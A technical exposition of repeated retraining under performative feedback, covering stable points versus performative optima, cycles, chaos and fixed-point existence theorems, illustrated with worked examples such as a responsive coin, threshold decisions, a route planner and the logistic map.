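# Repeated retraining under feedback: fixed points, cycles and failures to converge

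## What happens when a model is retrained on data that its predecessor shaped?

Repeated retraining is the practice of fitting a predictive model to recent data, deploying it, collecting new data while it is in use, and then repeating the process with a new model. When people act on a model's predictions, they change the data used to train the next one. For example, a forecast of light traffic on a road draws drivers to it, and an election forecast can change who turns out to vote. Textbook machine learning assumes instead that the data come from a fixed source, so that refitting only makes the model a more accurate description of that source. With feedback, the sequence of models can settle on a single model, alternate between several forever, or diverge without limit.

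Credit scoring is the standard example. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) describe a bank that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default and charges a higher interest rate when the estimate is high. The higher rate makes repayment harder, so these customers default more often than the bank's old records suggest. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), adds that applicants may also respond to the model, for example by changing their payment patterns, so that correlations in the old records no longer hold. The bank could perhaps account for the interest rate by conditioning its predictions on it, but the survey regards the applicants' own adjustments as harder to deal with. Both effects make the model less accurate, and the bank refits it on the newest loans. The new scores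 change interest rates and give applicants new reasons to adjust, so the data shift again.

The literature calls such predictions performative, after the philosophers' term for utterances like "I promise", which perform an act and do not describe one. Their effect can run in either direction. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, contrasts online recommendations, which can be self-fulfilling because users click on whatever the model puts at the top, with traffic predictions, which can be self-negating because drivers crowd onto the road that looked clear. He writes the average outcome as a weighted sum:

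mean outcome = a × stable signal + b × deployed prediction

The stable signal is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. On a video platform that predicts watch time, it might be the quality of the video. The prediction also affects watch time, because the platform gives more prominence to videos with long predicted watch times. The weight a is the signal strength and b is the feedback coefficient (Hardt uses α and β). Feedback is self-fulfilling when b is positive and self-negating when b is negative.

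### The loop in symbols

The symbol θ denotes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The distribution map D gives, for every θ, the distribution of data D(θ) that results from deploying that model. Perdomo and colleagues built one such map for a simulation on credit records from the data-science site Kaggle. Each simulated applicant wants the lowest possible predicted risk of default and can alter some features, such as the number of open credit lines, subject to a penalty that grows with the square of the change. The applicant's best choice is to move those features against the model's weights, from x to x − εθ, where a larger constant ε means a smaller penalty and therefore a larger change. These changes don't affect whether the applicant defaults, so D(θ) is the distribution of the altered records with their original outcomes.

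For simplicity, the definition assumes that a model produces the same data whenever the bank deploys it, regardless of what the bank deployed before. The basic theory also assumes that the bank fits each model to the full distribution, as if it had unlimited data from every round.

Much of what follows rests on one quantity, the decoupled risk L(m, d). It is the expected loss (the average size of the error, on some chosen scale) of model m on the data that deployed model d produces. Perdomo and colleagues write the deployed model first; the order here puts first the model that the fit can choose. Retraining takes the deployed d and returns the model with the lowest loss on d's data, which defines the retraining map G:

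G(d) = the m that minimises L(m, d)

Starting from θ₀, the bank deploys θ₁ = G(θ₀), then θ₂ = G(θ₁), and so on. A model is a stable point, or "performatively stable", if the bank can deploy it, collect fresh data, retrain and get the same model back, so that G(θ) = θ. A performative optimum is the model with the lowest loss on the data it produces itself, the minimiser of L(θ, θ). A model can have either property without the other.

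Retraining is myopic because the fit varies m and holds d fixed, even though deploying the chosen m will put it in d's place. Minimising L(θ, θ) would vary both together. The slope of L(θ, θ) has two parts, one from the change in predictions on given data and one from the change in the data, and a refit uses only the first. Programmers sometimes arrange this on purpose with a stop-gradient, an operation that leaves a number unchanged but makes the software treat its derivative as zero. A training step on L(θ, stopgrad(θ)) improves predictions on the present data without rewarding changes that make the data easier to predict.

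A bank's loan records do not show what the records would have been under another model. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that this makes it harder to verify that a model is optimal than that it is stable. To test for stability, a developer refits on data collected under the current model and checks whether another model does better on those data. No such test exists for optimality, because data from one deployment do not in general reveal how another model would perform if deployed.

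### A coin that responds to its forecast

An example from Perdomo and colleagues can be worked by hand. A coin carries a visible mark X, either +1 or −1, and comes up heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX. The model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, so θ sets how strongly the forecast depends on the mark. The term μX is the mark's effect on the coin regardless of the forecast, and εθX is the additional effect caused by the forecast. If μ and ε are both 0.2, then Hardt's equation has a = 0.2 and b = 0.2, with X as the stable signal and outcomes and predictions measured from 1/2.

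With squared error as the loss, the decoupled risk works out as

L(m, d) = 1/4 − 2m(0.2 + 0.2d) + m²

For any fixed d this is a parabola in m with its lowest point at m = 0.2 + 0.2d, so G(d) = 0.2 + 0.2d. Suppose the developer starts with θ = 0, which gives even odds whatever the mark. Coins marked +1 then come up heads 70% of the time, and the refit gives θ = 0.2. The new forecast raises the frequency to 74%, so the next refit gives 0.24, and the one after that 0.248. Each change is a fifth the size of the previous one, and the sequence approaches μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, the only stable point.

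The performative optimum is the θ that minimizes the loss when the same θ determines both the predictions and the data distribution. That loss is 1/4 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 1/3.

| Model deployed | θ | Forecast of heads for X = +1 | Actual frequency of heads | Loss on its own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.2500 |
| After one refit | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
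| After two refits | 0.24 | 0.740 | 0.748 | 0.1886 |
| After three refits | 0.248 | 0.748 | 0.750 | 0.1877 |
| Stable point | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Performative optimum | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The loss is lower at the optimum than at the stable point, even though the forecast is wrong by almost seven percentage points at the optimum and exactly right at the stable point, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. When heads has probability p, even a perfectly accurate forecast has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.1875 at the stable point (p = 0.75) and 0.1789 at the optimum (p = 0.767). The exaggerated forecast lowers this error by 0.0086 by making the coin more lopsided, while its inaccuracy adds only 0.0044.

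Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two effects learning and steering. If the developer moved from θ = 0.25 to θ = 1/3 and the coin did not react, the loss would rise from 0.1875 to 0.1944, because the forecast would fit the existing data less well (learning). The coin's reaction (steering) then lowers the loss by 0.0111, to 0.1833, which is less than it was before the move. Retraining never produces this gain and would undo it. A developer who deployed θ = 1/3 and then refitted would get θ = 0.267, with a loss of 0.1789 on the data at hand. Once deployed, that model would have a loss of 0.1860, higher than the 0.1833 of the model it replaced, and further refits would lead back to θ = 0.25.

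With ε = −0.2, the coin leans away from the forecast. Retraining from 0 now gives 0.2, 0.16 and 0.168, alternating above and below the stable point at 1/6. The optimum is 1/7, smaller than the stable forecast, because a larger forecast now makes the coin harder to predict. Both versions converge only because the feedback is weak. At ε = −1, the corrections would not shrink, and the models would alternate between 0 and 0.2 forever.

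### From economic forecasts to retraining

The problem is older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible in principle, because a forecast that the public took seriously would change the activity it described. Adjusting the forecast for this reaction seemed to lead to a regress, since people would react to the adjusted forecast too. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing on prices, and Herbert Simon, writing on election forecasts, answered with a theorem. Let R(P) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes P, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, there is at least one P for which R(P) = P, and a forecaster who publishes that value will be right. Accounts differ on what prompted the work. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sees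 it as a response to the debate that the sociologist Robert Merton began in 1948 with his work on self-fulfilling prophecies, whereas Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that Simon said he had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek.

The theorem proved that a correct public forecast exists but, as Perdomo observes, gave no efficient way to find it. A forecaster would have to know R, including how far the public believes the forecast, and Palacio-Vera doubts that forecasters will necessarily ever learn this much. Trial and error isn't guaranteed to find it either. Roger Buck argued in 1963 that correct public prediction is possible if a sequence of forecasts, each adjusted for the reaction to the one before, converges. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that this was a tempting mistake about their theorem.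 Repeated retraining produces the same kind of sequence, which may not converge to a fixed point even if one exists.

In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues extended the question to machine learning. The forecasters of 1954 published one number about the whole economy or electorate. A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person from that person's features, and people can respond by changing their features as well as their outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that the newer theory also no longer assumes that perfect prediction is possible. This is why the stable point differs from the optimum. A 1954 forecast that comes exactly true has no error left to remove, but the coin's stable point at θ = 0.25 still leaves an error of 0.1875, which a different model could reduce by changing the coin's bias.

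On 11 December 2021 the pseudonymous author tailcalled, in *Transforming myopic optimization to ordinary optimization*, put the question to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI-safety research, in terms of myopic optimisation. The post's proposal was to construct an ordinary function of a single model whose lowest points match the fixed points of the myopic process. That function is the gap:

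gap(x) = L(x, x) − the minimum over m of L(m, x)

The gap is the improvement a refit appears to offer over x on the data x has produced. It cannot be negative, since x is one of the candidates for m, and it is zero exactly at stable points. If no stable point exists, the gap is never zero, and a model that minimises it is only one that a refit would appear to improve least. For the coin with ε = 0.2, the gap is (0.8x − 0.2)², which is 0.04 at the starting model, zero at 0.25 and 0.0044 at the performative optimum. A developer can estimate the deployed model's gap from the data that model has produced, but minimising the gap directly would require knowing how the data change with x, and the minimisation need not follow the same path as retraining.

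## Why can retraining cycle for ever?

A refit never raises the loss on the current data. If the data stay fixed, the loss depends only on the model, so a developer who accepts only changes that lower it can never return to an earlier model. If there are also finitely many models to choose from, the search must eventually stop.

With feedback, a refit guarantees only that

L(new, old) ≤ L(old, old)

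In words, the new model does at least as well as the old one on the data that the old one produced. After deployment the new model faces its own data, where its loss is L(new, new), and this may be higher than L(old, old). The change in loss from one deployment to the next has two parts:

L(new, new) − L(old, old) = [L(new, old) − L(old, old)] + [L(new, new) − L(new, old)]

The left bracket is the effect of learning. It is never positive, and its size equals the old model's gap. The right bracket is the effect of steering, which can have either sign and can outweigh any gain from learning.

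In the coin example, when the developer refitted from the performative optimum, steering raised the loss by more than learning lowered it. Those refits still converged, so a rise in loss does not by itself mean that the models will cycle. In a cycle, the sequence returns to an earlier model, and the loss returns to its earlier value. Over each full cycle, steering therefore raises the loss by exactly as much as learning lowers it.

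### Decisions with a threshold

Perdomo and colleagues give a small example. The model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, used as the forecast for everyone, and the loss is the squared error. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2, and 1 if θ is below 1/2. Suppose the developer deploys θ = 1. The outcome is 0, so the loss is 1, and the best fit to the new data is θ = 0. This model fits those data perfectly, but deploying it changes the outcome to 1, so its loss is also 1. The next refit gives θ = 1 again, and θ alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

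No stable point exists in this example, because every forecast leads to an outcome on the other side of the threshold. The performative optimum is θ = 1/2, with a loss of 1/4. One round of retraining moves the model from there to θ = 0, because θ = 1/2 produces an outcome of 0 and θ = 0 fits that outcome best. The two models that retraining alternates between have the highest loss of any in the range.

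Outcomes can jump in this way whenever people act on a prediction only if it passes a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give the example of physicians who intervene when a patient's predicted probability of disease exceeds a fixed threshold, and cite empirical work on such behaviour in medicine, education and online search. That work supports the claim that the distribution map can be discontinuous, but it does not show that models in those fields cycle, because a jump produces a cycle only if it lies in the right place and goes in the right direction.

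As a less extreme example, suppose that patients of a certain type fall ill with probability 60% if untreated and 20% if treated, and that physicians treat them when the forecast is 50% or more. If the model forecasts 60%, physicians treat these patients and 20% fall ill. The refitted model therefore forecasts 20%, the physicians stop treating, and the rate goes back to 60%. If the physicians' threshold were 70%, they would not treat at a forecast of 60%, so that forecast would be correct and stable. A forecast of 20% would be stable with a threshold of 15%, because the physicians would keep treating. The cycle occurs only when the threshold is above the treated risk and no higher than the untreated risk.

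If the action makes the outcome more likely, no threshold satisfies this condition. Suppose a bank's borrowers default 10% of the time at the normal interest rate and 20% at a higher rate, which the bank charges when the forecast is at least 15%. Both 10% and 20% are then stable forecasts, and retraining stays at whichever one matches the interest rate the bank charged first. Kehrenberg and colleagues correctly write that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if the distribution map can jump, but the bank's models still settle after one refit.

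### A loss with no curvature

In the threshold example, the data change abruptly. Another example from Perdomo and colleagues produces the same alternation even though the data change smoothly and by an arbitrarily small amount. The model θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is βyθ, where β is a positive constant.

This could describe a route planner with two roads. The planner sends every driver south at θ = 1, every driver north at θ = −1, and half each way at θ = 0. The outcome y is the extra delay on the southern road, which grows with the share of drivers who take it. If the average of the two roads' delays stays constant, the loss measures how much longer the typical driver waits than under an even split.

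The decoupled risk is

L(m, d) = εβdm

If the deployed d is positive, the southern road is slower and the loss is lowest at m = −1, so the refit sends everyone north. The northern road then becomes slower, and the next refit sends everyone south. From any starting point other than 0, the models alternate between 1 and −1. Each refit appears to lower the loss from εβ to −εβ, but deploying the new model raises it back to εβ.

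Here a stable point does exist. At d = 0 the two roads are equally fast and every model has the same loss, so 0 ties with every other model as the best fit to its own data. It is also the performative optimum, because L(θ, θ) = εβθ², which is lowest at 0 and highest at 1 and −1. As in the threshold example, retraining moves between the two worst models. Weakening the feedback does not stop the cycle. If ε falls to a thousandth of its value, the delays shrink by the same factor, but the refits still go from one end of the range to the other. This is because the loss on any fixed data is a straight line, so unless the roads are equally fast, the best fit is at one end of the range, and even a slight imbalance in the data determines which.

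Curvature in the loss removes this particular defect, but it does not rule out cycles under weak feedback. Perdomo and colleagues also construct a loss that is curved everywhere but has a kink:

loss = C max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)²

The quadratic term pulls θ towards 1, while the term with the large weight C lowers the loss as the product yθ falls, down to a floor of −1. Take y = 0.1θ, C = 100 and γ = 1. When θ = 2 is deployed, y is 0.2, and refitting gives θ = −5, where the product reaches its floor. Deploying θ = −5 changes y to −0.5, and the next refit returns to θ = 2. The two models alternate forever, although θ = 1/11 is a stable point. A smaller ε makes the swings wider, because θ must move further for the product to reach its floor.

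### Three models in a circle

Retraining can cycle through three models that beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a developer can choose among these models, and a model's loss is 0 on data from the model it beats, 1/2 on its own data, and 1 on data from the model that beats it.

| Model evaluated | On data from Rock | On data from Paper | On data from Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
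| Paper | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Scissors | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Fraud detection could have this structure if fraudsters knew three tricks and responded to each detector with the trick that only the next detector reliably catches. With Rock deployed, Paper fits the data best, with a loss of 0 compared with Rock's 1/2. Once the developer deploys Paper, the data change and Paper's loss rises to 1/2. Scissors now fits best, and once Scissors is deployed, Rock does, so the cycle repeats. Each refit appears to reduce the loss by 1/2, but the data change after deployment and the loss returns to 1/2.

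All three models in this example have a loss of 1/2 on their own data, so all are performative optima, but none is stable. The deployed loss is also a poor guide to whether retraining has settled, because it would stay flat while the model changed at every round. Each new model would also get a perfect score when tested on recent data before deployment.

Retraining can be described formally as a game. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, describe retraining with one model as a game that a forecaster plays against himself, in which the loss from a choice depends on his own past choices. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, set up a game with two players. One chooses a forecast to get the best score, and the other sets the probability of the event to what it would be after that forecast. Stable points are the equilibria of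 this game, in which neither player gains by changing a choice alone. Retraining corresponds to the players taking turns, each making the best reply to the other's last move. Best replies can cycle for ever even in simple games, as they always do in rock-paper-scissors.

Deploying each of the three models a third of the time would remove the apparent gain, because every model would then have a loss of 1/2 on the pooled data. Farina and Perdomo call such a combination a performatively stable mixture.

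### Smooth feedback can produce any pattern

The examples so far have a jump, a loss without enough curvature or smoothness, or a finite list of models. None of these is necessary. Suppose that the loss is the squared error and that deploying θ produces exactly the outcome g(θ). The decoupled risk is then

L(m, d) = (g(d) − m)²

which is lowest at m = g(d), as long as g(d) is one of the available models. The retraining map G is therefore g itself. The developer deploys θ, observes g(θ), and makes that number the next model. The loss of a deployed model is (g(θ) − θ)², which in this case is also its gap, since a refit always reaches zero error on the data at hand.

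Perdomo and colleagues use this device with a straight line, g(θ) = 1 + εθ. When ε = 1, each refit raises the model by 1, and no stable point exists. When ε > 1, there is a stable point at 1/(1 − ε), but retraining from any other starting model moves away from it without limit. By the same derivation, for any continuous function g that takes a set of models into itself, there is a distribution map for which retraining follows g. Retraining can therefore produce any behaviour that repeatedly applying such a function can produce.

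The result also holds for random outcomes and for some scoring rules other than squared error. Treutlein and Hudson consider forecasts of a yes-or-no event whose probability is f(p) after a forecast of p. They assume a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the squared or logarithmic score, under which only a forecast equal to the true probability gets the best expected score. The best refit after p is then f(p), so here too retraining applies f repeatedly.

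A standard function for showing what can happen is the logistic map,

g(θ) = rθ(1 − θ)

with θ between 0 and 1 and r between 0 and 4. The biologist Robert May made it well known in 1976, as a simple model of animal populations. For retraining, θ could be the forecast attendance at a weekly event, as a share of capacity. Few people go to an event that they expect to be empty, and few go to one that they expect to be packed. The parameter r sets how strongly attendance responds. For r above 1, there is a stable point at 1 − 1/r, besides the one at zero.

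| r | Stable point above zero | Where retraining ends up | Loss of each deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0 |
| 3.2 | 0.688 | 0.513, 0.799, repeating | 0.082, 0.082 |
| 3.83 | 0.739 | 0.156, 0.505, 0.957, repeating | 0.121, 0.205, 0.642 |
| 4 | 0.750 | no repeating pattern | varies |

The last two columns describe almost every starting model. A few exceptional starts, such as the stable point itself, behave differently.

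At r = 3.2 the stable point is 0.6875, and a model deployed there would have no error. But if a developer starts at 0.690, retraining moves the model further from that point. The refits give 0.684, 0.691, 0.683 and 0.693, and each error is about 1.2 times the previous one. The swings grow until the models alternate between 0.513 and 0.799. The loss rises from almost zero to 0.082, even though each refit fits the latest data perfectly.

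As r increases further, the two-cycle gives way to a four-cycle at about r = 3.45, then to an eight-cycle, and so on through ever shorter intervals of r. Irregular behaviour begins near 3.57, but short cycles reappear at some higher values, including a three-cycle at r = 3.83. A theorem published by Oleksandr Sharkovsky in 1964 implies that a continuous map on an interval with a cycle of length three also has cycles of every other length. At r = 3.83 the others are unstable, so a developer would see only the three-cycle.

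At r = 4 the models are chaotic, meaning tiny differences between starting points grow until the sequences are unrelated. Starting models of 0.300 and 0.301 lead to 0.994 and 0.996 after three refits, but to 0.448 and 0.719 after eight. A developer with limited data makes an error of at least 0.001 in most refits, so even a developer who knew the function g exactly could not predict which model would be in use ten rounds later.

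The construction proves that retraining can cycle or become chaotic even when the feedback is smooth and the loss is well-behaved. It does not show that these outcomes are common, because the logistic map was chosen for convenience, not estimated from how a real audience responds.

### Which kinds of feedback produce cycles

When the model is a single number θ and each refit returns g(θ), whether retraining can cycle depends mostly on the slope of g. Suppose first that g is continuous and increasing, so that feedback is self-fulfilling everywhere. If the first refit raises the forecast, the outcome rises too, so the next refit raises the forecast again or leaves it unchanged. Likewise, if the first refit lowers the forecast, later refits never raise it. The sequence therefore can't cycle. It converges to a stable point if the range is bounded, and may diverge if it is unbounded.

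Self-fulfilling feedback has a different problem, which is that it may have several stable points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast, and the probability becomes

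f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This function increases over almost the whole range, and its fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. An initial forecast of 50% falls to 47.6% after one refit and towards 10% with further refits. An initial forecast of 70% rises to 71.8% after one refit and then towards 90%. The newspaper's forecasts settle in both cases, but the value they settle on depends on the first forecast it published.

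If g is decreasing, feedback is self-negating everywhere, and a forecast that is too high leads to one that is too low. Applying a decreasing function twice gives an increasing one, so the sequence formed by every second model either never rises or never falls. If g is also continuous and the range is bounded, the models approach either a stable point or a two-cycle, so longer cycles and chaos are impossible.

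In Hardt's equation for the mean outcome, b sets the strength of the response. Hardt shows that, with squared error, each refit multiplies the distance from the stable point by b. When b is negative, the swings shrink if b is above −1, keep their size at −1, as they did for the coin, and grow below −1. A purely linear response therefore gives a lasting cycle only when b is exactly −1. Real outcomes usually have limits, however, and these turn growing swings into a lasting cycle over a wide range of strengths. Suppose that after a forecast of p, the share of drivers who take a road is 1.5 − 2p, cut off at 0 and 1. The stable forecast is 0.5. Starting from 0.51, refits give 0.48, 0.54, 0.42, 0.66, 0.18, 1 and 0, and the forecast then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A steeper response would look more like the jump in the threshold example.

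The update rule also matters, because a decreasing response rules out chaos only if each round is a full refit. Piliouras and Yu study forecasts whose influence on the outcome is linear and self-negating, with model weights that are non-negative and add up to one. Instead of refitting, their learner takes a step in each round by multiplying every weight by an exponential factor that depends on the slope of the loss, then rescaling the weights. They report that, for any fixed step size, sufficiently strong influence leads to Li–Yorke chaos even with two features, whether there is one learner or several. Li–Yorke chaos means that there is an uncountable set of starting models from which any two sequences repeatedly come arbitrarily close but also keep moving apart. With two features, the model has only one free weight. A full refit would make the new weight a decreasing function of the old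 one, so it could not produce anything more complex than a two-cycle.

Feedback can also change direction within the range of forecasts. In the attendance example, attendance rises with the forecast up to 50% of capacity and falls beyond that. This reversal allows the logistic map to have longer cycles and chaos under full refitting. It does not guarantee them, because at r = 2.8 the map has the same shape but retraining converges.

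Most models make many predictions at once. Hardt extends his equation to let b differ from one kind of case to another. If the developer can fit each kind separately, some of a model's predictions may settle while others alternate, and an average over all of them could hide the alternation. He also allows the prediction for one kind of case to affect the outcomes of another, which makes cycles possible even when no prediction affects its own outcome. For example, suppose a model forecasts how many trend-setters and how many followers will visit a club, each measured as a deviation from the usual number. Followers come when the model forecasts many trend-setters, and trend-setters stay away when it forecasts many followers:

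followers = forecast for trend-setters

trend-setters = −(forecast for followers)

If the first forecast is 1 for followers and 0 for trend-setters, the refits give (0, −1), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and then (1, 0) again, a cycle of length four. The forecasts would spiral in towards the usual numbers if both effects were 10% weaker, and outwards if both were 10% stronger.

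## When does a fixed point exist, and how hard is it to find?

In the attendance example with r = 4, the forecasts never settle, although a forecast of 75% would come true every week. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable point exists if the models, the loss and the distribution map meet the following conditions. The set of models must be closed, bounded and convex, where convex means that it contains the average of any two of its members. The loss must be convex in the model (a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph) and must change continuously with the model and the data. Finally, the distribution map must have finite sensitivity, meaning that some number ε satisfies

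W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × (distance between θ and θ′)

for every pair of models. W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. The theorem sets no upper limit on ε, so the feedback can be arbitrarily strong as long as the data do not jump.

### Why a stable point must exist

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a pencil line to explain the argument for models with a single parameter. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 1, and we plot G(θ) against θ together with the diagonal, where G(θ) = θ. At θ = 0 the graph starts on or above the diagonal, because no model lies below 0. At θ = 1 it ends on or below the diagonal, because no model lies above 1. An unbroken pencil line from one end to the other, however steep, must touch the diagonal, and retraining leaves the model at that point unchanged.

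For models with several parameters, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem can show that a fixed point exists. It states that a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself leaves at least one point where it is. Retraining maps the set of models into itself, since the refit chooses from the same set. If every dataset has exactly one best fit, the retraining map G is also continuous, so the theorem applies whenever the set of models is closed, bounded and convex.

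G can jump where several models fit equally well. In the route-planner example, every model fits equally well at θ = 0, and the graph of G jumps from 1 to −1 as θ passes that point. Including all the best fits there adds a vertical line from −1 to 1, which closes the jump and crosses the diagonal. Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's to maps of this kind, which assign a set of points to each point. Each set must be nonempty and convex, and the graph must be closed, so that a limit of best fits is itself a best fit.

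The proof by Perdomo and colleagues shows that retraining meets these requirements. A continuous loss on a closed and bounded set has a minimum, so a best fit always exists. If two models tie for the lowest loss, convexity of the loss means that any average of them does at least as well, so the best fits form a convex set. For the last requirement, take deployed models d₁, d₂, … that approach d, with best fits m₁, m₂, … that approach m. For any alternative model k,

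L(mₙ, dₙ) ≤ L(k, dₙ)

and because L is continuous, L(m, d) ≤ L(k, d) in the limit. The proof needs finite sensitivity only for this step, to keep L from jumping as d changes.

Neural networks do not satisfy the theorem's conditions, because their loss is not convex in the weights. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) works with the prediction functions instead of the weights, and proves existence with Schauder's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to infinite-dimensional spaces. This helps because squared error is convex in the predictions even when it is not convex in the weights. But the set of prediction functions must also be convex and compact (the counterpart of closed and bounded). For a network of fixed size it usually isn't convex, because representing the average of two networks' predictions may require a larger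 network.

### How a stable point can disappear

In the threshold example, the graph of G jumps across the diagonal at θ = 1/2. θ = 0 is the only best fit there, so there are no tied best fits to fill the gap.

Restricting the set of models can also leave no stable point. If a forecast of θ leads to an outcome of 1 − θ, then 1/2 is stable, but a developer who can publish only 0 or 1 has no stable forecast. The rock-paper-scissors detectors are another finite set without a stable point. A continuous set can also lack one if it isn't convex. Suppose an app forecasts the busiest hour at a gym that is open all day and night, and members respond by coming an hour later than the forecast. That later hour becomes the busiest, so the forecasts move round the clock forever. The possible forecasts lie on the rim of a clock face, which is closed and bounded but not convex, because the point halfway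 between two points on the rim is not on the rim.

If the set of models is unbounded, retraining can keep moving the model without limit. For example, when every outcome is 1 more than the forecast (a signal of 1 and b = 1 in Hardt's equation), each retraining raises the forecast by 1. Capping the forecasts at 10 makes the theorem apply, but the stable point it guarantees is the cap itself. Retraining raises the forecast to 10 and keeps it there, although the outcome is then 11.

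Non-convex losses can remove the stable point even if the feedback is smooth and weak. Take

L(m, d) = (m² − 1)² + εdm

for models between −2 and 2. The first term has two equally deep valleys, at −1 and 1, and the second is the route planner's. If d is positive, the left valley is slightly deeper and the best fit lies near −1. If d is negative, the best fit lies near 1. At d = 0 the valleys tie, but the tie includes only −1 and 1 and not the models between them, so it does not close the jump. No stable point exists, however small ε is.

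For non-convex losses, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker condition, first-order stability. A model meets it if the slope of the loss on the model's own data gives no direction of improvement within the set. With ε = 0.4, the example has three such points, at 0 and at about ±0.95. The model at 0.95 is at the bottom of the shallower of the loss's two valleys on its own data. A full refit would move it to the other valley, but training each new model by small steps from the old one would keep it at 0.95.

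### Applicants who react too precisely

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, show that a standard assumption from economics can also remove stable points. They study accept-or-reject decisions about people who know the rule exactly and change their features only if acceptance is worth the cost. Such people either move exactly to the acceptance threshold or don't move at all, which leaves a cluster at the threshold and a gap just below it.

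Suppose a bank's applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an applicant with original score s repays with probability s. The bank wants to accept those who are more likely than not to repay, and each applicant can raise their score by up to 0.2 without becoming more likely to repay. If the bank sets the threshold at 0.65, everyone between 0.45 and 0.65 moves up to it. On average 55% of them repay, so the bank should accept them. Everyone still below the threshold has a score under 0.45, so the bank should reject them. The threshold is therefore stable, as is every other threshold from 0.6 to 0.7.

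Now suppose that a tenth of applicants, chosen at random, never change their scores. At a threshold of 0.65, some of them remain between 0.5 and 0.65 and are more likely than not to repay, so a refit lowers the threshold to 0.5 to accept them. The same reasoning rules out every threshold above 0.5. At 0.5, the other applicants with scores between 0.3 and 0.5 raise their scores to the threshold. Only 40% of these applicants repay, so the next refit raises the threshold slightly to exclude them. At lower thresholds, the applicants who move up are even less likely to repay, so no stable threshold exists.

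Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that stable points disappear in this way whenever any positive fraction of people, chosen at random, do not react. The data in this example change gradually as the threshold moves, but a tiny change in the threshold accepts or rejects the whole crowd, so the expected loss jumps. They propose a model in which each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Because the errors are random and differ from person to person, the crowd spreads out and stable points exist again. They consider this model more realistic, since credit scores, for instance, do not cluster at a common lending cutoff.

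### More than one stable point

The existence theorem does not determine the number of stable points. If outcomes equal predictions (a signal of zero and b = 1), every forecast is stable. With one parameter, if the graph of the retraining map is never tangent to the diagonal, it must cross the diagonal an odd number of times, since it starts above and ends below. At every second crossing, the graph passes from below the diagonal to above it, so its slope is greater than 1 and retraining moves nearby parameter values away from the point.

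In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the middle fixed point, 60%, is unstable under retraining. Near it, each refit multiplies the forecast's distance from 60% by about 1.2. Near the other two fixed points, each refit shrinks the distance, multiplying it by 0.4 near 10% and by 0.64 near 90%. A forecast of 60% would be exactly right if the newspaper published it, but retraining would almost never find it.

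### Testing for a stable point with the gap

The gap is zero only at stable points, so one exists exactly when the gap's lowest value is zero. In the threshold example, the gap is x² for forecasts x of 1/2 or more and (1 − x)² for lower ones. It never falls below 1/4, so there is no stable point.

The gap adapts the duality gap from game theory. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the duality gap of a pair of choices is the total the players could gain if each changed their choice while the other's stayed fixed. It is zero exactly at an equilibrium. In the two-player version of retraining, one player supplies the data and the other fits the model. When model x faces its own data, the first player has nothing to gain, so the total is what the second could gain by refitting.

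Searching for the lowest gap requires a new deployment and a complete refit for each model tried, because calculating the gap involves finding a minimum over all models. A search that only accepts reductions in the gap can also stop at a model where the gap is low but not zero.

Minimising the gap can also lead to a different stable point than retraining does. In the bank-run example with squared error, the gap is (f(p) − p)², which peaks at 30% and falls to zero at 60%. Starting from a forecast of 50%, a downhill search on the gap therefore leads to 60%, while retraining leads to 10%.

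### Finding a stable point when retraining cycles

With one parameter, a developer can find a stable point even if retraining cycles. In the attendance example with r = 3.83, retraining ends in a three-cycle. A forecast of 50% leads to attendance of about 96%, above the forecast, and a forecast of 100% leads to attendance of zero, below the forecast. A stable point must therefore lie between 50% and 100%. The developer can then try 75%, which leads to 72%, again below the forecast, so a stable point lies between 50% and 75%. Each trial halves the range, so ten trials locate the stable point, at about 73.9%, to within 0.05 percentage points.

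This method relies on the order of points on a line, which points in a space of many parameters don't have. A version of it still works under weak feedback. Researchers measure the strength of feedback by the feedback ratio

ρ = εβ/γ

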